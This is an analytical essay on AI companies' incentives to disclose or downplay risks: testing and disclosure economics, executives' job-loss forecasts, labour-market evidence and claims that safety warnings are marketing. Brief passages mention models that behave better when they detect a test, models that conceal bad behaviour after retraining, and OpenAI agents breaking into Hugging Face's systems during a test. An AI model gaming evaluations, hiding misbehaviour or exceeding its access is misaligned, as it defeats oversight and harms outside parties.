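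Grossman's solution for qualities that buyers can't verify is a warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but he can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to guarantee it reveals that he expects trouble. An AI company could likewise promise to pay for any damage its model does. This might work for small failures, but a company can't credibly promise to pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, the limit that Shavell described. Grossman also assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the chance of an AI accident also depends on what customers let the model do.

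A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Suppose half of all models are safe and always pass, while the other half are dangerous but behave well enough to pass half the time. Then a third of the models that pass are dangerous, and the public could not identify them even if every company published every result. A good test score is therefore much weaker evidence than a count of apples.

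Companies can often also choose which test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who start out knowing no more than buyers do and can pay for a test of their choice. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. A developer's statement that its model did not cross a danger threshold has this pass/fail form, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold. DeMarzo and colleagues find that raising the certification standard could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests.

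### The motive not to test

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a manager has information, but an AI company can usually decide whether to look for it. A law that requires companies to publish their test results can therefore make them less willing to test.

Suppose a company doesn't know how dangerous its model is, and a test would cost it the equivalent of 5 points. The law requires companies to publish whatever they find, and they all obey, so the public takes silence to mean that there was no test and rates a silent company at 50. If the company tests, its rating is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100, which also averages 50. Testing would leave it 5 points worse off on average, so it doesn't test.

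Without the law, if the public still puts silent companies at 50, a company can test privately, publish a 0 and hide a 100. The public's rating of it then averages about 33 instead of 50, a gain of 17 points for a cost of 5. Other companies will do the same, and once the public realises this, it becomes suspicious of silence. A company that hasn't tested then needs to do so to clear its name, and the public ends up learning everything. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

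Without a law, silence exposes the worst companies only if every company can afford testing. If some can't afford the test or don't know how to run it, the public again can't tell ignorance from concealment, and the worst companies can hide, as they do in Dye's model.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) finds that mandatory disclosure makes consumers better off for any given amount of information that companies hold. But companies gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society. An earlier version of the paper (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) found that the same holds when companies are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, the difference disappears because the company is indifferent about revealing the risk. This holds only for harm that the company could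 pay for in full.

Shavell (1994), by contrast, finds in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. He distinguishes information that only lets its owner learn something early from information that can make what is being sold more valuable. A test that only improves a company's image may not be worth its cost to society. But if the results lead a hospital to keep a dangerous model away from its patient records, the test may be worth far more than it costs. So for serious AI risks, too little testing seems a greater worry than too much.

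The motive to avoid testing is also weaker when a company can fix what it finds. In the disclosure-law example, suppose engineers could bring a model from 100 down to 50 before release. The company would expect to end up at about 33 after testing, so it would gain from the test even though the law forced it to publish the remaining danger. AI companies test their models partly for this reason. They have least reason to test for a flaw that nobody knows how to repair, although the public would badly want to know about it. An example is a tendency to conceal bad behaviour that remains even after the model is trained further.

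### What disclosure rules need

A rule that only requires companies to publish what they find therefore rewards them for not looking. Requiring them to list their tests, while leaving the results optional, has much the same drawback. The public would assume the worst about any listed test without a result, so a company that feared a bad result would avoid running the test. Either rule works better alongside a duty to test. Someone other than the company should also set the tests and the pass mark, because the company may choose tests its model can easily pass.

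Heavier penalties for concealment don't reliably help either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must compensate buyers if he is caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages or the chance of getting caught go up, the seller discloses less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller keeps quiet. The result may not apply to people harmed by a rogue system, since they may never have bought anything from its developer, but it is a reason not to rely on customer lawsuits to force disclosure.

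Milgrom's condition, that the buyer can check whether the seller has reported everything, suggests a more direct remedy. A company could be required to declare that it holds no other relevant results, and to let an inspector compare the declaration with its internal test records. The inspector would only need to confirm that the company had run the required tests and left out no failures, without publishing the details of a dangerous capability. The public would then know how to interpret the company's silence.

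## Job losses: an incentive that points both ways

An AI company has little to gain from telling customers that its own model may escape their control. It has more to gain from predicting job losses, because savings on wages are part of what it sells. An employer who hears that AI will soon do half her clerks' work may want to buy it, and an investor may conclude that the market for AI is as big as the wage bill it could replace. But the clerks hear the same forecast as a threat, and so do voters and legislators, who can respond with taxes, labour laws or limits on data centres.

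In May 2025 Dario Amodei himself suggested such a tax, with the government taking perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue and redistributing it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He added that this was obviously not in his economic interest. On Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, the tax would cost the company about $2.4 billion a year.

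A company that cares only about profit therefore has no reason to stick to one forecast. It would like employers to expect large savings and voters to expect few job losses. This makes a low public forecast fairly weak evidence of downplaying. It would be stronger evidence if a company promised its customers savings on staff while telling the public that jobs were safe.

### Can the investment pay off without replacing workers?

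Hinton believes the companies' spending already commits them to replacing workers. *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reports that he told Bloomberg on 31 October 2025 that they were betting on massive job replacement "because that's where the big money is going to be". According to Bloomberg's figures, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would raise their capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion the following year, and OpenAI had just announced about $1 trillion in infrastructure deals. Asked whether such investments could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton said, "I believe that it can't."

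He was less absolute the next month, in a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders. He said selling AI that does workers' jobs more cheaply would be "one of the main sources of money" for the roughly trillion dollars going into chips and data centres, according to *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026). He also compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, saying you can see clearly for a year or two but have no idea what is coming in ten.

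The number of jobs that would have to go depends heavily on how much customers pay for AI. Suppose investors want $200 billion a year back on their $1 trillion investment, after running costs, and customers pay AI companies half of what they save on wages. Customers would then have to save $400 billion a year. At $100,000 a job, that is four million jobs, a serious loss but only about 2.5 per cent of American employment.

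Customers may pay much less than half. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) used records from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, to study firms that had relied on freelancers. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) report in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that for every dollar these firms cut from online freelance work, they spent only about three cents more on AI. At that rate, $200 billion in revenue would mean replacing $6.7 trillion in wages, or 67 million jobs. Freelance marketplaces are a poor guide to salaried work, and prices may change. But if AI stays this cheap, replacing workers could pay for the investment only on an enormous scale, so it is less likely to be the only source of the money.

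Customers could also pay for AI by selling more. Suppose AI lets each worker produce 25 per cent more, and competition passes the whole gain on to buyers in lower prices. If e is the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to price, the number of workers needed is multiplied by

1.25^(e − 1).

Employers need 11 per cent fewer workers if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and 25 per cent more if it is 2. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) likewise notes that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on demand.

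Hinton's "can't" is therefore too strong. He would need to show that demand for most of what AI helps to produce responds weakly to price, and he didn't try to in these remarks. The response probably differs between industries, since a tax office has a fixed number of returns to check, while businesses might want far more software if it were cheaper. Higher sales also don't guarantee that jobs are safe, because if a firm that buys AI takes customers from a rival that doesn't, the rival may lay people off.

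### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year capable of writing code like a mid-level engineer. Amodei went much further in the Axios interview, published on 28 May 2025, saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years.

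He also said that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and that producers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest" about it. Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately told its reporters they shared his concern. If so, those executives were knowingly downplaying the risk. But Axios didn't name or quote them, so readers can't compare their private views with their public statements.

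In June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, sent a memo predicting that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. In a January 2026 essay Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He wrote that, if progress continued at its current pace, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was not certain. In February Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, gave the shortest timeline, saying that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months.

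That spring several of them softened their tone. Lichtenberg (2026) reported Amodei's change in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, written on 5 May, the day of an Anthropic briefing for the finance industry. Amodei now invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that using something more efficiently can increase total use of it. If AI automates 90 per cent of a job, he said, people do the other 10 per cent, and that part "kind of expands to be 100%" of their work. This would make each worker about ten times as productive. For everyone to stay employed, customers would have to buy about ten times as much, which is plausible for some products but unlikely for payroll processing.

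In late May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that his side had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (*Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times). In an interview for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that month, he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). On 8 June Suleyman said he expected AI to help white-collar workers with their tasks, not to replace their roles, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "fully automated".

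Zuckerberg told the magazine Complex that "in theory there should be more jobs in the future, not less", provided businesses increase workers' productivity faster than they automate the work. In February, Jassy had already begun to talk about AI creating jobs. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, has predicted that AI will transform every job and probably lead to a four-day week. His prediction doesn't clearly downplay job losses, because a "transformed" job could be better or could need half as many people.

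Amodei's retreat was only partial. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he had given his warnings so that policymakers and businesses could adapt. But he still saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which he thought might be an intrinsic property of the technology. He gave no figure or date, so this warning is harder to test than his earlier one. In a framework of the same name, released with the essay, Anthropic recommends government responses to unemployment of roughly 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unprecedented level. Amodei mentioned economic disruption again in his listing-day message in November 2026.

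Some accounts make the change look bigger than it was by misquoting the original forecast. Amodei had said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The Wall Street Journal's report dropped the words "white-collar", and Mousicos wrote that he had predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. Altman was also already an optimist before 2026. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's prosperity would find it unimaginable.

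### Two explanations for the change of tone

David Autor, an MIT economist who studies technology and work, offered the Journal two explanations. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected. Or they may have realised that it was "simply bad business" to tell people that their own product would wreck the economy. Both could be true, even of the same person, but they lead us to expect different things.

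| | If executives learned from the labour market | If the warning was bad for business |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Forecasts fall after good employment data and rise again after bad data | Forecasts fall when the public turns hostile, or before the company needs investors or political favours |
| Audiences | Employers, investors and legislators hear the same forecast | Each audience hears the version that suits the company |
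| Internal forecasts | They fall along with the public ones | They stay high, and so do sales and hiring plans that depend on them |

The timing somewhat supports the commercial explanation. Amodei, Altman and Suleyman all changed their tone within about five weeks, and none of the dated forecasts had expired. Suleyman's deadline was at least eight months away, and Amodei's ran until May 2030. A year without mass unemployment is modest evidence against a forecast that allows up to five years.

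Public opinion had also turned against AI. In a poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, only about 30 per cent of Democrats and half of Republicans wanted America to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with 77 per cent of technology founders. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership at the Wharton School, told the Journal that executives needed to build data centres and faced the threat of regulation, which gave their comments "a political component".

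But people who read the same statistics and talk to each other may also change their minds together, and Altman's admission probably made it easier for others to follow. Amodei's conduct fits the commercial explanation less well. In June, the month Anthropic announced its preliminary stock-market filing, he renewed his warning about lasting job losses and proposed a universal basic income. He would have been unlikely to do this then if he had wanted only to reassure investors and voters.

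His statements to different audiences are harder to interpret. At the time of the finance briefing in May, he stressed how much more each worker could produce, and a month later he told policymakers to prepare for permanent job losses. A company that tailored its message to its audience would do the same. But the two statements don't contradict each other, because the essay says openly that Anthropic tries to steer customers towards new sources of revenue and not only towards cutting costs. Finding a real inconsistency would require looking at what Anthropic's sales staff promise. If they mainly sell reductions in headcount, the essay gives a misleading picture of the business.

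Outsiders have no internal forecasts from before and after the change. The closest evidence is a July 2026 summary of 18 months of Anthropic's research by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June. It had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that customers automate with Claude, Anthropic's model, than among others.

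McCrory's forecast runs to mid-2027 and Amodei's to 2030, so both could turn out right. Still, the chief executive sounds gloomier than his own economist, and we would expect the reverse if he were hiding an alarming internal forecast. McCrory's employer has an interest in his findings, so they need support from people outside the company.

Altman said he was surprised that entry-level jobs had survived, but he didn't say how many job losses he had expected or how many he now expects. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether he changed his forecast by more than the data justified.

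### What happened to young workers

The most detailed American evidence on entry-level jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs.

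Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The fall was steepest in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them rather than to help them do it, as we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff.

By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened during the year when executives became more cheerful, and for roughly the workers Amodei had warned about. This weakens the claim that the executives simply followed the data. It doesn't refute Altman, who may have expected far worse, and even a gap of 19 per cent is well short of the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

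The gap is also easy to miss in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11 per cent fall in their employment is less than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. An executive who looked only at overall unemployment could honestly have concluded that little had happened.

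Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. Highly exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have suffered from other changes, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates, the difference shrank to 9 points. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, it shrank from 19 to 6 points, and they could no longer rule out that there was no difference. The adjustment may hide some of AI's effect, because AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

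Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their position relative to the least exposed occupations peaked in mid-2020 and then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, but the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level, so a return to normal can't explain the whole fall.

National surveys show a smaller effect. In the American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the true figure may have been zero. The comparable ADP figure was 13 points. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so its figures may overstate the national change. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, also sees a generally softening labour market and little evidence that AI has reduced employment in the most exposed occupations.

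Other researchers dispute the cause. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This weakens the case that AI is the cause, although staff may use it without encouragement.

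### Do firms that buy AI hire more people?

Kharazian and colleagues could identify which firms bought AI, which the payroll study cannot do. They linked Ramp's payment records to staff numbers that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates from online professional profiles. Their sample covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would.

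Kharazian and colleagues divided the firms that adopted AI by their AI spending per employee. Over the two years after adoption, the top third had on average 10.2 per cent more staff than the comparison firms, and 12 per cent more entry-level staff. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change. They conclude that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss".

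That conclusion goes further than the results. The heavy-spending group had only 1,664 firms, with an average of about 27 employees each. They spent about $34 a month per employee, so a firm of average size would have spent roughly $900 a month. The 3,969 light spenders were much larger and employed about 17 times as many people in total. Most employees of firms that bought AI therefore worked at firms where headcount did not measurably change. When Kharazian and colleagues looked at industries separately, the increase was statistically significant only in Information, which includes many software and media firms.

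Firms that expect to grow may also spend more on AI for that reason. The comparison with later adopters removes only some of this problem. In 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, staff numbers at the heavy spenders already differed significantly from those at the comparison firms. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio. Ramp, which handles business payments, doesn't depend on AI as an AI developer does, but it profits when its customers grow. The paper also advises young people to choose employers that use AI.

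Brynjolfsson also objects that firms adopting AI may take business from those that don't, so "employment can rise among adopters even as exposed occupations shrink economy-wide", as he wrote in a post quoted in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026). The payroll study and the Ramp study could therefore both be right. Kharazian told the magazine that there were no broad job losses in the rest of the sample, either. But comparing adopters with firms that have yet to adopt can't show whether the whole economy has gained or lost jobs.

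Altman told CNBC that, among the companies he knew, those that had adopted AI most were also hiring most. The Ramp study partly supports this for small technology firms, but it offers little evidence about banks, insurers or government offices, where much of the clerical work is.

### What employers expect

Surveys of chief executives show what AI companies' customers want to hear. The consulting firm EY-Parthenon surveys 1,200 chief executives in 21 countries every quarter, according to EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability, AI* (2026). It found that the share who expected AI investment to cut headcount significantly fell from about 46 per cent in January 2025 to 20 per cent in May 2026.

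If many customers had stopped expecting to cut staff, promising job cuts would have become a weaker sales pitch. AI executives might then have changed their message to suit customers, or both groups might have learned from the same disappointing projects. The two published figures are 16 months apart and don't show who changed first.

A survey of 415 chief executives by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange gives a different impression. Nearly 43 per cent expected to reduce their focus on junior roles over the next two years, according to VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles in Shift Driven by AI* (2026). Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026) reports that this was twice the 2025 share, and that 45 per cent were holding their headcount flat, up from 31 per cent.

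A company can hire fewer juniors without making significant cuts overall, so the surveys don't necessarily conflict. Together they are quite consistent with the payroll data, which show fairly stable total employment and fewer openings for beginners. But the surveys record what chief executives say, not what they do, and employers have their own reasons not to announce plans to replace people. Both consulting firms also advise companies on such plans. Andrea Guerzoni of EY-Parthenon said the real risk was a growing skills gap, not widespread job losses, according to Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*. That conclusion suits the firm's commercial interests, since it sells advice on transforming the workforce.

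### Layoffs blamed on AI

Employers can also exaggerate job losses from AI. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are weak, may prefer to say that AI has made the company more efficient. Investors may reward the claim. Jack Dorsey used AI as a rationale for cutting 40 per cent of the staff at his payments company, Block, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Kharazian and colleagues advise readers to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI. Their evidence is an average over small, growing firms, so it can't show why a particular company, such as Block, cut its staff.

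Amazon did the opposite. Jassy's memo had predicted that AI would shrink the company's workforce, but when Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs in October 2025, he attributed them to "culture". Amazon also denied that a further 16,000 layoffs were related to its adoption of AI. Either the prediction or the denials may have been accurate, so these layoffs are not proof that the memo was right or that AI replaces nobody.

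People use the phrase "because of AI" loosely, as Meta's case shows. In May 2026 the company began laying off 8,000 workers, and the Journal included it among firms making cuts to free money for AI spending. Workers laid off for that reason lose their jobs because of AI even if no machine takes over their work. But their dismissal isn't evidence that AI can do their work, so a forecaster should count these layoffs separately from the losses that Amodei predicted.

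Ford may have overestimated how much AI could do. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said in 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. The company later hired several hundred engineers because of concerns about the quality of automated work. Executives may also receive overly optimistic reports from their own staff. In a survey by the consulting firm Emergn, about 20 per cent of American business leaders said the reports they received on AI projects were more positive than the facts supported.

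To check whether AI caused a layoff, an outsider would want to know whether the company was using AI for that work before the cuts, whether the same amount of work still gets done, and whether the company has quietly rehired people or sent the work to contractors. Few companies publish this. Announced layoffs are also a poor measure of job losses from AI, because the payroll study found that the gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. Axios reported in 2025 that executives were discussing whether to leave vacancies unfilled until they knew what AI could do, and that few wanted to admit it publicly. A company that cuts jobs this way has no layoff to announce, and the people it would have hired don't know they missed out on a job.

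## The opposite claim: that companies gain by exaggerating the danger

Many critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger for financial gain. They say fear makes the companies' products look powerful, draws attention away from harm that AI already does, or leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If these critics are right, people should discount the companies' warnings rather than suspect that the truth is worse.

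### Danger as a sales pitch

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Customers who hear that an AI system could threaten civilisation may assume it can also handle their accounts. Olson's examples include models that companies held back. In 2019 OpenAI said that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and the only effect Olson sees is more curiosity about OpenAI. In spring 2026 Anthropic said much the same about a model called Mythos and gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon.

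Olson concedes that outsiders can't easily judge the Mythos warning without seeing the model. But Anthropic's evidence was that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and their makers can check whether the flaws exist, while they can't check a forecast of human extinction in the same way.

Other critics think the warnings are aimed at different audiences. The investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 American housing collapse, calls them self-serving "hype and puffery" (Goble, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, 2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks doomsday arguments help AI companies recruit a certain kind of person (CityNews, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026).

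Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, made a similar charge when OpenAI and Anthropic announced their preliminary stock-market filings in June 2026. He told Daily Sabah that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash against AI. But while Olson thinks alarm impresses people, Marcus thinks a promise of restraint calms people who are already alarmed, which is closer to downplaying the danger than to exaggerating it. The timing fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, which no longer plans to list before 2027, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*.

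### Distraction from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that "the real danger is not in the future" but in what AI does now. Her examples are job losses, surveillance and the growing concentration of power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk has drawn attention away from dangers such as military AI systems, which already help to kill people.

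On this view, companies exaggerate the danger of rogue systems to downplay other risks. The view contradicts the claim that companies understate the danger of rogue systems, but supports the claim that they understate job losses. It doesn't fit Dario Amodei well, because he has warned loudly about both rogue systems and job losses.

The two kinds of harm also overlap. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both critics who want more attention for present harms and people who worry that AI will escape human control can cite this break-in.

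### Rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made similar arguments.

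The argument is strongest for rules with a high fixed cost. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. That would be about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. A law that exempted small developers would have the opposite effect.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute makes a milder version of this claim in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many people in the industry hold their safety views "very genuinely", but that the views are also convenient, because OpenAI and Anthropic have little protection from cheaper competitors. Many of these competitors offer open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own computers. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four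 months behind the leading closed American models. Rules that held back open-weight models would be worth a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic.

But companies have also fought safety rules. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. They would be unlikely to do that if they simply wanted alarm to lead to regulation. They may still want rules of their own design, so critics need to examine each proposal and ask, as Goble suggests, who could afford to comply with it.

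### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For his first point, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both began warning the public about catastrophic risk in 2023, when neither worked for a major AI company. Alexander says Hinton quit Google to do this. Hinton calls that story a myth, but he had no employer to please after he left. LeCun, who isn't worried about such risks, runs a $3 billion AI company.

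Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and kept warning about AI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. These people are probably sincere, since they gave up or risked money. But worried employees are more likely to resign publicly than contented ones, so we can't infer from the list how common their views are.

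### What the AI Impacts survey found

Alexander's broader evidence is a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which ran in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. The researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

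The general version of the survey question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents instead got a version limited to the next hundred years, and others got one about humans failing to control advanced AI. The average answer across the three versions was 18.2 per cent, and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The median on the general version was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

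A low response rate could mean that mostly frightened people replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitations did not mention risk. In 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median as the whole group, 5 per cent. Such bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The survey separates industry from academia only roughly. AI Impacts reports that both groups had medians of at least 5 per cent in 2023, but one could still have been well above the other, and "industry" includes companies that have nothing to gain from fear of frontier AI. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the six venues. The survey therefore can't confirm that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. But Alexander doesn't need such a strong claim. If companies had invented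 the danger to make money, we would not expect half of a mostly academic sample to put it at 10 per cent or more.

The exact numbers deserve little trust. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that one random group in the 2023 round gave a median of 10 per cent for catastrophe through loss of control. Another gave 5 per cent for the same catastrophe through AI of any kind, which can't be less likely because it includes loss of control. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, against 3 per cent for AI experts. Most superforecasters had no AI company to promote either, so people without a stake can disagree widely about the risk.

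Worried researchers also disagreed on what to do. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

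The AI Impacts survey also bears on Whittaker's argument. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers can evidently worry about the distant danger without forgetting the present ones, although newspapers and legislators may find it harder to pay attention to both.

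### Warnings older than the companies

Alexander also argues that the leaders believed in the danger long before they could profit from it. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to stop superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing organisations could learn to cooperate.

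That year Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might avoid an arms race by building a coalition of AI developers. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, commercial pressure inside OpenAI worked against the safety message.

In February 2015, months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman also warned on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

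These records make it hard to argue that Amodei or Altman invented their fears for investors, but a sincere belief in 2013 or 2015 doesn't show that their later statements were candid. Altman's September 2024 essay did not mention extinction, and the only specific drawback it gave was change in the labour market. By 2026 he was warning of grave danger again. He may have changed his mind twice, or only changed what he thought was useful to say.

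If frightening forecasts attract investors and recruits, they will favour founders who sincerely make such forecasts. The industry will then sound more alarmed than the evidence justifies, even if nobody in it exaggerates on purpose. Alexander's history is good evidence against a plot, but it doesn't rule out this kind of selection.

### Would such a plot work?

Alexander's third point is that frightening people would be a foolish way for an AI company to make money. Events in November 2026 offer some support. Early that month the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and two days later investors sold technology shares because they feared a crackdown on AI and data centres. The shares lost more than $2 trillion in value, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). The next day, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential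 investors say* (2026) reported that some potential investors doubted Anthropic could still list that month.

The companies' warnings may have added to this backlash, but they weren't its only cause. Voters also objected to the effect of data centres on energy bills and the environment (Rahman, 2026, *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*).

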